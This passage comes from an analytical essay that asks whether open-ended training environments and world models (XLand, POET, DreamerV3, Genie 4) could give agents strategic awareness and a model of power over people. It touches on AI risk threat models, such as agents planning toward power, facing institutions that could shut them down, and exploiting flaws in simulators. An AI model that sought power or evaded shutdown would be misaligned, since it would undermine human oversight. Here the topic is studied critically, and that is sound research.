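In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) score a level by its learnability instead of its regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. In the maze example, this gives ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19, for the 20-step maze and 0 for the others, including the 50-step maze, which has a regret of 0.50 but which the protagonist never solves. Scoring by learnability therefore concentrates practice on levels the agent can already solve some of the time.

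When a task includes an opponent, the hardest arena and the hardest opponent, chosen separately, may not be the hardest combination. MAESTRO, a method from Mikayel Samvelyan's thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, keeps a population of co-players and a separate store of high-regret arenas for each one, so that it can choose the two together. As training went on, it selected laser-tag arenas with more walls and racing tracks with more sharp turns.

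All of these methods make the learner's data less stable. As *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains, the curriculum determines what the learner experiences, and the learner's behaviour determines what the curriculum does next. The mixture of environments therefore shifts during training, in addition to the usual shift as the policy changes. So a supply of suitable new tasks doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps learning from them.

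### The Adaptive Agent

XLand's main tests measured how well an agent did on a new task without practice. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) instead wanted an agent that could learn a task while playing it. They extended XLand with production rules. When a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, for example, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. The environment can hide all or part of a rule from the player.

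In one test, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one in the arena. A hidden rule creates one from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs. The agent has to try combinations and remember the results.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The arena then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, and one training episode contains up to six trials of the same task. Because rewards in later trials count too, the agent can get more reward overall by spending the first trial finding out how the task works. Training slowly adjusts the network until it has, in effect, learned a procedure for learning quickly. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. During testing, the network's weights stay fixed, so all the improvement comes from what the agent holds in memory.

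The automatic curriculum drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. It used prioritised level replay and estimated regret from errors in the agent's predictions of future reward. Bauer and colleagues counted only errors in the last trial, since errors in earlier trials may just mean the agent is still exploring. The selected tasks became more complex over time, although the method did not select for complexity directly. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks.

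Given more trials, the Adaptive Agent improved on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. Bauer and colleagues also varied the scale of training:

- **Model size.** They tested networks whose main component had between 6 million and 265 million parameters. Larger ones did better, especially with several trials and on the tasks where scores were lowest. But the largest network did worse than a much smaller one unless it first learned from a small teacher.
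- **Number of tasks.** A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, and the larger network benefited more.
- **Complexity of tasks.** When the tasks were too simple, this limited the benefit of a larger network. A greater number of similar tasks is therefore no substitute for more demanding ones.

For comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-built tasks after practising on 23 others. Both the people and the agent improved over repeated trials, and the agent improved about as fast as the people or faster. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores. People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

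The Adaptive Agent is better evidence for premise 3 than the hide-and-seek agents. A fixed reflex can't adjust to whichever of two hidden rules applies in the current world, so the agent must keep some record of how that world works. The record could be fairly crude, such as a list of pairs to avoid and a route that worked. The training method includes a predictive model, but it predicts rewards and the agent's own actions, not the state of the arena, and only four steps (about half a second) ahead.

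The hidden facts were also about objects. In the multi-agent version, both players always had the same goal, so an agent could benefit from dividing up the work but never from outwitting its partner.

### Language models that write the tasks

XLand's generator can only combine parts that its designers specified. A language model can write a new environment as a program, and it also encodes some information about what is worth learning. OMNI-EPIC, an earlier system that Faldor worked on, uses language models to propose interesting tasks and write the code for them. Mitsides and colleagues credit it with finding environments that are new and learnable, but object that it treats them as separate challenges rather than as steps in a progression.

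Dreaming in Code trains an agent for Craftax, a game in which players gather resources, make equipment and fight their way down through dungeons. The system selects a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. A language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level and then writes it in Python. The code can change the map, the starting equipment, the combat rules and the goal. The system discards programs that crash in a short test run. A fifth of training always takes place in the full game.

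Craftax gives such large rewards for simple things like eating and collecting resources that an agent may ignore a level's intended goal. The language model then can't distinguish a level that is too hard from one whose goal the agent isn't pursuing. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal of at least twice the agent's recent return in the full game.

The agent's average return was 17% higher than the strongest alternative's, and it won some late-game fights that earlier methods had never won. The language model also began to withdraw resources it had supplied in easier levels, as a teacher might.

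This complicates the contrast between learning from environments and learning from human data. The Craftax agent isn't trained on text, but a model trained on a great deal of it chooses what the agent practises. SIMA 2, a more recent agent from Google DeepMind, also has a model that sets its tasks. If such an agent became strategically aware, the human knowledge behind its curriculum would be partly responsible, even if the agent itself had been trained from scratch.

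### What the variety consists of

The extended XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, built from a small set of components. Objects come in four shapes (wall, cube, sphere and pyramid) and three colours (black, purple and yellow). The possible conditions are that two things are touching, that they are near each other, that a player is holding something, that one thing has a clear view of another, or that one of these is false.

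The large numbers come from combining these parts. Four shapes and three colours make 12 kinds of object. A rule that turns two objects into a third therefore has 12³ = 1,728 possible versions, and five such rules have 1,728⁵, or about 10¹⁶, possible combinations. Some of these are equivalent, but the total is still enormous, and all of them involve only coloured shapes.

The original XLand offers somewhat more social variety because its players can be rivals. They can take an object from another player, push them off a hill or tag them out of the arena for three seconds. Each of these actions gives a player a small amount of power over another. But players can't speak, make offers or issue believable threats. They can't own anything after the episode ends, and they belong to no organisation that could grant or revoke their authority. Humans can control XLand players, but the co-players in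 training were other trained agents and simple scripted policies.

Craftax has richer combat and equipment, which a language model can rearrange in many ways. But the game engine stays fixed, so new levels still consist of maps, items, monsters and rules for how they interact.

Generated task spaces therefore support premise 1 much better than premise 2. They can supply far more new tasks than an agent could play, but the agent has no reason to learn about anything that appears in none of them. The XLand agents had trained on millions of tasks without inescapable pits, and they walked into the first one they met. An agent trained in the same worlds would be at least as unprepared for a person it had to persuade or an institution that could shut it down.

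## Measuring open-endedness, and why complexity levels off

XLand has more tasks than any agent could play, but many of these tasks may just recombine the same parts, so their number alone doesn't show that the challenges keep growing. To judge premise 1, we need a way to tell growth from recombination, and evidence about how long real systems keep growing. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds evolving populations inside computers, have worked on both problems since the early 1990s. More recently, machine learning researchers have proposed a definition of open-endedness that also covers learning agents.

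### A definition based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be game strategies, organisms or scientific papers. The observer studies the artefacts up to time t, forms a statistical model of them, and uses it to predict the artefact that will appear at a later time T. The expected error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

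Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be an artefact further ahead that is harder to predict. Learnability means that a longer history always makes a given artefact easier to predict. These invented errors fit both conditions:

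| | Error on artefact 4 | Error on artefact 5 | Error on artefact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing 2 artefacts | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After seeing 3 artefacts | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

A television that shows a random digit every second fails on novelty. An observer can learn that all ten digits are equally common, but the digit an hour from now is no harder to predict than the next one. In a variation from Hughes and colleagues, someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel. The picture may continue to surprise the observer, but having seen the earlier channels doesn't help them predict the next one, so the system fails on learnability.

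In self-play on a fixed game, the artefacts are the successive policies. Policies for noughts and crosses soon reach the point where they can't improve, and after that there is nothing new to predict. Policies for Go can keep improving for much longer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts because it found winning moves that professionals considered unlikely, people improved by studying its play, and it kept finding policies that beat people who had learned from the earlier ones.

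Human science is an everyday example of open-endedness. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers in a line of work makes the later ones easier to predict. In the definition, the observer's choice of error measure determines which features of an artefact count as interesting, just as the student ignores a paper's font. The observer has to choose this measure without knowing anything about the system.

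Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on the observer. Suppose an oracle already knows the best strategy for Go and only tries to predict how often each new policy will beat that strategy. The oracle would never find a policy novel. An average player would be surprised earlier in training than a professional, but would eventually find the play too unusual to learn from.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches and how much they remember. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the Adaptive Agent's novelty starts to plateau after about a month of training, so they call the agent finitely open-ended with a time horizon of one month. Someone reading progressively harder Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended for years, but a reader who has forgotten the article on derivatives can't use it to understand the one on the chain rule.

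The learnability condition fails if a single misleading artefact makes a later one harder to predict, so Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker version that only requires this to be improbable. The novelty condition sets no minimum rate. If the error on artefact T were 1 − 1/T, it would rise forever without reaching 1, so a system could satisfy the condition while each new artefact added less novelty than the last.

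### Measures from artificial life

The older measures don't need an observer who makes predictions. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives every component of an evolving population a counter. A component might be a genotype or a family of species, and its counter goes up by one for each time step it exists. Suppose a population at step 10 contains only genotype A, which has existed for all ten steps, and genotype B, which has existed for four. The population's diversity is 2, its total activity is 14 and its mean activity is 7.

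A genotype can also survive by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and Packard's group runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the population in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real one but to randomly chosen individuals. The group then measures new activity from the components whose counters have just passed the level that luck could explain.

Bedau and colleagues sort systems into three classes. In the first, nothing adaptive happens. In the second, new adaptations keep arriving but diversity stays within bounds. In the third, new adaptations keep arriving and diversity grows without bound. They put the fossil record in the third class and John Holland's simulation Echo in the second. Echo's agents fight, trade and mate, so a world can contain a fair amount of social interaction and still have bounded diversity.

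These statistics can count stability as progress. If natural selection preserves a single genotype unchanged, that genotype's counter will keep increasing forever. Using the median instead of the mean helps, but a population could still pass if just over half of its components never change.

A related problem is that the real population and its shadow drift apart by chance. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon deals with this by resetting the shadow to match the real population after every measurement. Stout and Spector tried to fool this version of the test with random drift, fixed goals and goals that changed at regular intervals, but it classified none of their populations as unbounded.

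*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) measures open-endedness in four ways. It first discards every component whose descendants die out within a set number of generations. Suppose that components A and B passed this filter at the last check, and that A, C and D pass it now, making up a half, a quarter and a quarter of the survivors. D had also passed once much earlier in the run.

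- Change counts the survivors that were absent at the last check. C and D were both absent, so change is 2.
- Novelty counts the survivors that have never passed the filter before. Only C qualifies, so novelty is 1.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the proportions, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.5 bits here. It is higher when there are more types and when they are more evenly balanced.
- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful sites in any surviving genome. A site is meaningful if knocking it out lowers the organism's fitness.

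Each of these measures has a weakness. A population can show change just by cycling through old solutions. A high mutation rate inflates novelty, because useless variants appear so often that some last long enough to pass the filter. In a test with simple bit-string genomes, only the populations with a high mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end, and their complexity was lower than normal. Robustness lowers the complexity score, because if a genome carries a spare copy of an important instruction, knocking out either copy does no harm, so neither counts. The ecology measure tracks the variety of genotypes, which is only a proxy for the variety of ecological niches that organisms occupy.

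Channon also objects to the filter itself, since a component can persist for a long time without being useful.

### POET's count of solved environments

Bedau's statistics and the MODES measures suit populations of organisms. For reinforcement learners, a more natural approach is to count challenges, as Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, do. POET trains two-legged simulated walkers on obstacle courses, with one agent assigned to each course. It repeats three steps:

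1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents are doing well, discards any new course that is too easy or too hard for the existing agents, and keeps the most novel of the rest.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It periodically tests the agents on each other's courses. If one does better than the current agent there, a copy takes over.

Enhanced POET has a new measure of novelty, which counts a course as new to the extent that the agents rank in a new order on it. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but ranks first on a course with high stumps because the same gait lets it step over them. The measure uses no information about stumps or walking, so it could work in a quite different world.

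Wang and colleagues measure progress with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every agent so far, including archived ones, and if some agent eventually solves it. The first condition excludes repeats, and the second excludes impossible environments.

The count is some evidence of real learning. Wang and colleagues took courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and tried to solve them with the same computing budget, both directly and through a hand-made curriculum that gradually changed the terrain from flat ground to its final shape. Both approaches solved early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. So the later courses were harder, and the agents needed skills they had picked up on other courses to solve them.

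ANNECS could still mislead because it measures newness relative to the system's own agents. If the agents learn narrow skills that fail after a small change in terrain, the total can keep rising while the kinds of terrain hardly change. A slower rise may mean either that the world is running out of challenges or only that each one takes longer to solve.

### Worlds that run out

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) repeats the field's general finding that most artificial evolutionary systems reach complexity plateaus. There are four main explanations, and the best way to tell them apart is to change one part of the system and see whether complexity keeps rising for longer.

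POET provides the clearest evidence that complexity can level off because the world is finite. The original version described each course with a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. Its ANNECS total levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because it was running out of new courses. Enhanced POET draws the terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can also grow, so in principle it can draw any landscape. With this and the other improvements, the total was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, although a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, but they expect the total to flatten eventually, once there are no new courses that this kind of walker could physically cross.

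Tierra is a less encouraging case. In Tom Ray's system, small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how many of a program's instructions affect its behaviour. Over a run of six billion executed instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. The original 80-instruction program had an estimated complexity of about 70 instructions, compared with about 34 for a 397-instruction program that appeared more than three billion executed instructions later. The run wasn't especially long, as Standish admits, so complexity may need more time to grow.

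Standish reports the common view that Tierra's programs quickly exhaust a fairly simple environment. Ray tried to fix this by running them on the internet, a naturally complex environment. His team got multicellular programs to persist under mutation but did not get the growth in complexity they wanted. A richer environment therefore isn't enough if the programs gain too little from using it or have no way to use it.

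Hide-and-seek also seems to have stopped at six stages because its finite world left no room for further stages, but Baker and colleagues did not test this by adding new kinds of objects.

Any computer has limited memory, so no artificial system can keep becoming more diverse forever. Channon suggests checking whether this limit rises each time the machine gets bigger. Only one self-contained artificial system, his own simulation Geb, has passed his tests so far. In Geb, agents with evolving neural networks compete and mate. Its complexity rises with the size of the world, but only logarithmically. Channon calculates that increasing the maximum population from 6,400 to 6.4 quadrillion would raise the most complex agent to about 53 active genes, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in a nematode worm.

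### Rewards that stop demanding more

Complexity can also level off because the organisms or agents have nothing more to gain from it. Avida resembles Tierra, but its designers can reward programs for completing useful tasks. In an environment without these tasks, a program succeeds only by copying itself quickly. Dolson and colleagues found that complexity there rose rapidly, then fell and levelled off, because shorter and simpler code copies faster. Earlier work had found that fitness in Avida keeps rising indefinitely, so the programs could still improve, but the remaining improvements didn't require greater complexity.

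The remedy was to give extra processing time to programs that compute simple logic functions. With these tasks, complexity was still rising at the end of the experiments. This is one of the better results in the field, but novelty in Avida still declined gradually, presumably because beneficial mutations became harder to find. Another limit is that people supplied the tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports the criticism that Avida's organisms do not interact directly, so the system needs an outside task to keep evolution from stagnating. A designer who has to keep adding tasks faces Leibo and colleagues' "problem problem" again.

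This explanation does not fit hide-and-seek very well. The hiders' reward was still falling after they learned to lock the boxes, because teams of one or two hiders often had too little time to lock them all. Neither team had reached its maximum reward, yet no new strategy appeared.

It probably does explain part of what happens when language models search for better programs. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) compares several such systems on the task of making a piece of code run in fewer processor cycles. Progress tended to level off in two of them, OpenEvolve and HyperAgents, once their way of choosing and altering programs stopped producing useful candidates. But any such task has a fastest possible program, so even an inventive search has to level off as it approaches that limit.

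### Learners and searches that get stuck

A learner may reach the limit of its capacity while its environment still contains more to learn. Hughes and colleagues attribute the Adaptive Agent's plateau partly to its task space and partly to the size of its network, which fits the results of its scaling tests. POET's walkers have networks with only two hidden layers of 40 units each, and *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) builds on Enhanced POET with agents whose networks can grow.

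Pretrained models are far larger, but many of the systems built on them keep the model frozen, so all the learning has to happen in the prompt, which holds earlier programs and their scores. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) examines what can go wrong. Most of this added context is the model's own earlier output, so the search keeps feeding a misleading line of reasoning back to the model. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, two popular search systems did worse than asking the model directly, and they did not improve as the search went on. The paper proposes training the model during the search.

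*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* keeps the model fixed and changes the search. When progress stalls, a second agent can rewrite the rules for choosing and altering programs. Progress then came in steps after each plateau. This helped, but the returns were clearly diminishing. Doubling the run from 100 iterations to 200 improved the best program from 1,138 cycles to 1,121, or about 1.5%.

### Loss of diversity

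The last of the four explanations is that the population's members become too similar to produce anything new. Undiscovered strategies may remain, but the members are all searching in the same place.

Recent systems built on language models often show this. *PACEvolve* (2026) finds that such systems often produce ideas similar to those already in their context rather than new ones. In *EvoGens* (2026), which evolves scientific ideas, novelty stopped rising after the first round, while diversity grew by smaller and smaller amounts. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) uses vision-language models in place of the human users of Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. In early trials with no limit on publishing, the models tended to publish one minor variation after another, even when the researchers had warned them against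 it.

One remedy is to force exploration. *ExpEvolve* (2026) declares a plateau when the best score has stayed the same, to within one part in 10,000, for three or five generations, depending on the setup. It then chooses what to try purely by an exploration bonus for two generations. It also records properties that nearly all of its best programs share, and later compares programs that have them with programs that don't.

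Another approach is to use several different models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studies groups of small language models that repeatedly train on their group's output. The number of models in the best-performing group increased with the number of training rounds, and this was still true at 20 rounds. Any fixed amount of diversity may therefore eventually be too little.

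But keeping a population diverse doesn't guarantee it will find anything new. In one of Dolson and colleagues' experiments, organisms lost fitness if they were too similar to others. This raised the change and ecology measures but not novelty at the end of the run, presumably because the population was cycling among genomes it had already discovered. Enhanced POET went further because it kept its agents diverse and had a larger supply of terrain.

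### How far premise 1 holds

The recent systems built on pretrained models still level off in most of these studies. The evidence is limited because several of the models are small, the runs are short (*ExpEvolve* evaluates only 200 programs), and a search for one good program isn't meant to go on forever.

Studies that aim directly at open-endedness have found modest effects. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model looks at a simulation and proposes what the simulation should evolve towards next. Novelty within a simulation, measured as one minus the greatest similarity between the final image and any earlier one, rose by only 0.009 ± 0.004. *Genesis* (2026) describes a system that evolves organisms without any score to maximise. It treats sustained growth in the complexity of what organisms express as the strict test of open-ended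 growth, and reports that no experiment has yet passed it.

Premise 1 requires the challenges to keep growing only until the agent has some use for a model of power, not forever, so a plateau is a problem only if it comes before that point. This weaker form of the premise is fairly plausible. Better terrain kept POET going for at least three times as long, and extra tasks kept complexity rising in Avida. In both cases people noticed a limit and removed it, which a developer training a commercial agent could do repeatedly. The strong form, in which a system keeps generating harder challenges on its own, has much less support. Geb is the best artificial example, and its complexity grows far too slowly to be of practical use.

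The strong form would still leave premise 2 open, since unlimited terrain would only make POET's agents better at walking. A long run of novelty doesn't even guarantee that a system explores its whole domain. Self-play made reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, superhuman at Go, but it didn't uncover strategies that researchers later found to beat them. Some of these strategies are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

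Hughes and colleagues' definition can make this more precise, because the observer chooses which errors matter. An observer might care only about predicting how one agent's actions change what people can do. POET contains no people, so this observer would never make an error and would find nothing novel in it. If the observer counted the players in hide-and-seek as people, the shelters and locked ramps would be novel for a while, and then the novelty would stop. For an agent to keep learning about power over people through open-ended training, the training world would have to remain open-ended for this observer, a much stronger requirement than a rising count of solved environments.

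## World models and generated worlds

Even if a training world kept supplying new situations that involved power over people, an agent might learn a new habit for each one. Premise 3 instead requires the agent to learn a model and plan with it, and the most direct way to get one is to build it into the agent. Google's *Project Genie* defines a world model as a system that predicts how an environment will change and how actions will affect it. Some developers put such a model inside an agent, which then practises on its own predictions. Others use the model as a simulated world to train a separate agent.

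### How DreamerV3 learns

In DreamerV3, the world model is part of the agent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3 as a single algorithm that could learn very different tasks without retuning. A revised version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* with results on more than 150 tasks.

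The agent consists of three neural networks. The world model makes predictions, the critic estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and the actor chooses actions. All three learn at the same time from a store of the agent's past experience:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a short code. The world model also keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions, and the code and memory together make up its current state.
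2. The world model predicts the next code from its memory alone, before it receives the next image. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training corrects these predictions against what actually happened, and also requires the model to reconstruct the image from its state, so the code can't leave out too much.
3. The actor practises inside the model. Starting from a stored situation, it picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for about 16 steps. The critic then estimates the return from that point on, and the actor becomes more likely to choose actions that led to high totals.

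Suppose that in one imagined sequence the agent earns a reward of 1 after 10 steps, and after 15 steps the critic expects a further return of 2. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the sequence is worth 0.997¹⁰ × 1 + 0.997¹⁵ × 2, or about 2.88. A second sequence earns nothing, and the critic expects a return of 1 at the end, so it is worth about 0.96. The actor shifts towards the choices in the better sequence without having tried either of them in the real environment. (The actual method blends estimates over several lengths.)

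DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it plays. The actor picks an action from the current state, and the world model's predictions shape its choices only through training. Whether this counts as planning in Carlsmith's sense is debatable. In situations like those it has trained on, the agent should behave much as a planner would. In an unfamiliar situation, the model might correctly predict the result of an action without that prediction affecting the actor's choice, at least until the actor had trained there.

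Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals matter, and found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations and much less on learning to predict rewards. This matters for premise 2 because such an agent can learn about things in its surroundings without being rewarded for it. If people were part of those surroundings, its model might learn to predict some of their behaviour. But the actor would still need a reward for using those predictions.

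### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 is best known for collecting diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and craft tools in a randomly generated world of blocks. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs a series of tools to reach them. Earlier agents had relied on recordings of human play or on a curriculum, but DreamerV3 used neither.

The designers broke the task into steps by giving the agent a reward of +1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Its reward also fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for each heart it recovered.

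The intermediate rewards matter because the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, which is 24,000 steps at 20 steps a second. At the start of the episode, a reward of 1 that far away is worth 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻³¹. A reward for the diamond alone would therefore have had practically no effect on the agent's first actions, even if the agent had found one. A training world could likewise reward steps towards power, whose benefits also tend to come late.

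Hafner and colleagues made several changes to the game as well:

- Blocks break faster. The actor chooses with some randomness, so it would hardly ever hold a button down for the hundreds of consecutive steps that some blocks require.
- The agent can craft an item with a single action and doesn't have to move objects around in a menu.
- The jump key stays pressed for 200 milliseconds, because a single step is too short to trigger a jump.
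- The episode no longer ends when diamond ore breaks. In the original environment, it often ended before the agent could pick up the diamond.

The agent receives the image, a count of the items it is carrying, and a record of which milestones it has reached. So although it learned without human data, people contributed a good deal of knowledge about how to get a diamond.

In the first set of experiments, 24 of DreamerV3's 40 training runs found at least one diamond in Minecraft. In the *Nature* version, all ten runs found one within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for about nine days. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found a diamond. But Hafner and colleagues report that even at the end of training, DreamerV3 collected a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. An agent that draws on human data has since completed the whole game, but DreamerV3 is better evidence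 of what an agent can learn from scratch.

### Learning the model from recorded play

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video instead of having it learn from scratch. Paid players had recorded the videos, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent never interacts with the game during training. It first learns to predict the videos, then learns to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practises inside its own world model.

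During that practice, the world model receives the agent's actions but not its current task. Hafner and colleagues withheld the task so that only actions can directly influence the predictions. Otherwise, the model might learn that players who are looking for diamonds tend to find them, and then predict diamonds wherever the agent was looking for them.

Dreamer 4 controls the game, including the crafting menus, with mouse and keyboard inputs. Given a sequence of prompts specifying which item to get next, it obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond figure isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's because the controls and episode lengths differ.

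Hafner and colleagues also trained a policy based on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on a much larger and more general dataset, to imitate the same players. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Even before practising in imagination, Dreamer 4's policy imitated the players better than the Gemma policy did. For digging and crafting, then, learning to predict the game was more useful than general knowledge. The result is weaker evidence about power over people, which human writing covers much more thoroughly than the timing of mouse clicks.

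To test Dreamer 4's world model itself, the team asked a person to play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. In that earlier model, a player who placed a few blocks soon saw large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

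The model needs little information about actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave it all the videos but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it got most or all of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure of image quality. They also withheld all actions from two regions of the game that look different from the rest, so the model saw these regions only on video. It still got about 80% of the benefit there. They conclude that such models learn most of what they know from unlabelled video, and they hope to use ordinary web videos in future, many of which show people dealing with each other.

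Murphy compares Dreamer 4's training to that of language models, although a language model uses a single network as both policy and world model. Dreamer 4's knowledge comes from the recordings, and the agent learns to use it through practice, so Dreamer 4 is closer to the rival account than DreamerV3 is.

### Worlds generated on demand

Dreamer 4's model covers one game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie models can generate a large variety of worlds from a description. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions, without storing a 3D map. Small errors tend to build up, but the worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes. If the user returns to a place after about a minute, it should look the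 same.

The user can also type an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest that such events could help agents learn to handle unexpected situations. The agent itself can do much less because, according to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 offers only camera controls and one general-purpose "interact" button.

DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual worlds. The team gave SIMA a goal in each generated world, and SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3. Genie 3 did not receive the goal, so it had to predict the results of those commands as it would for any other user.

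Google announced Genie 4, a real-time world model, on 28 October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it is Google's first such model to generate its own sound, and that only selected testers can use it so far. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, characters can speak with the user and with each other, and the user can change the world by typing instructions while it runs. Ethan Mollick, a business professor and early tester, generated a city of robots and horses from one sentence, then added a dragon and a friendly otter.

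Genie 4 also relies on Google's Gemini models. One of them, Gemini Omni, helps make appearances and behaviour realistic, while others interpret prompts, plan sequences of events and help keep the world coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan and passed it to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran. A character's sensible reactions in one of these worlds may therefore draw on what a language model learned from text as well as on patterns from video.

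Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and details in Genie 4 drift, especially in long sessions or after many edits, and that complex interactions between users and several independent agents remain a research problem. Genie 4 supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*, reports about two minutes, up from about one for Genie 3. Google DeepMind lists training agents such as SIMA among the future applications.

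### A model in the agent and a model around it

A Genie world can contain much knowledge that an agent training in it never acquires. Suppose Genie 4 generates a guard who lets visitors through if they sound confident. To produce this behaviour, the world model must have some representation of how guards respond to people. But an agent might get past the guard just by repeating a phrase that has worked before. Premise 3 would then hold for the environment but not for the agent, and strategic awareness is a property of the agent.

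In DreamerV3, the game engine rather than a learned model determines what happens, and the agent has its own model of the game. In Dreamer 4, the learned model is both part of the agent and its training environment, because the policy reads the model's internal state and trains on its predictions.

DreamerV3 keeps playing the real game, so it can detect and correct its world model's mistakes. An agent that trains only in a generated world has no real experience to check the model against. If the guard gives way because of a flaw in Genie 4, the agent will learn to exploit the flaw, much as the hide-and-seek seekers learned to surf on boxes.

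### Do general agents need a world model?

DreamerV3 has a world model because its designers gave it one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, under certain conditions, any sufficiently general agent must have learned one, whatever its design. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
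- The agent observes the full state, and it always chooses the same action when it has the same history and goal.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. A robot's goal might be to carry out a repair in several steps or else to find an engineer.
- The agent's failure rate is at most δ, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

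The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 30% of the time. The agent can either go left and then pull the lever 100 times, aiming for the hatch to open at most 50 times, or go right and then pull it 100 times, aiming for more than 50. A competent agent goes left, because that goal is far easier to achieve. As the threshold is lowered from 50, the agent should switch to going right at around 30, which reveals roughly how often the lever works.

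If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

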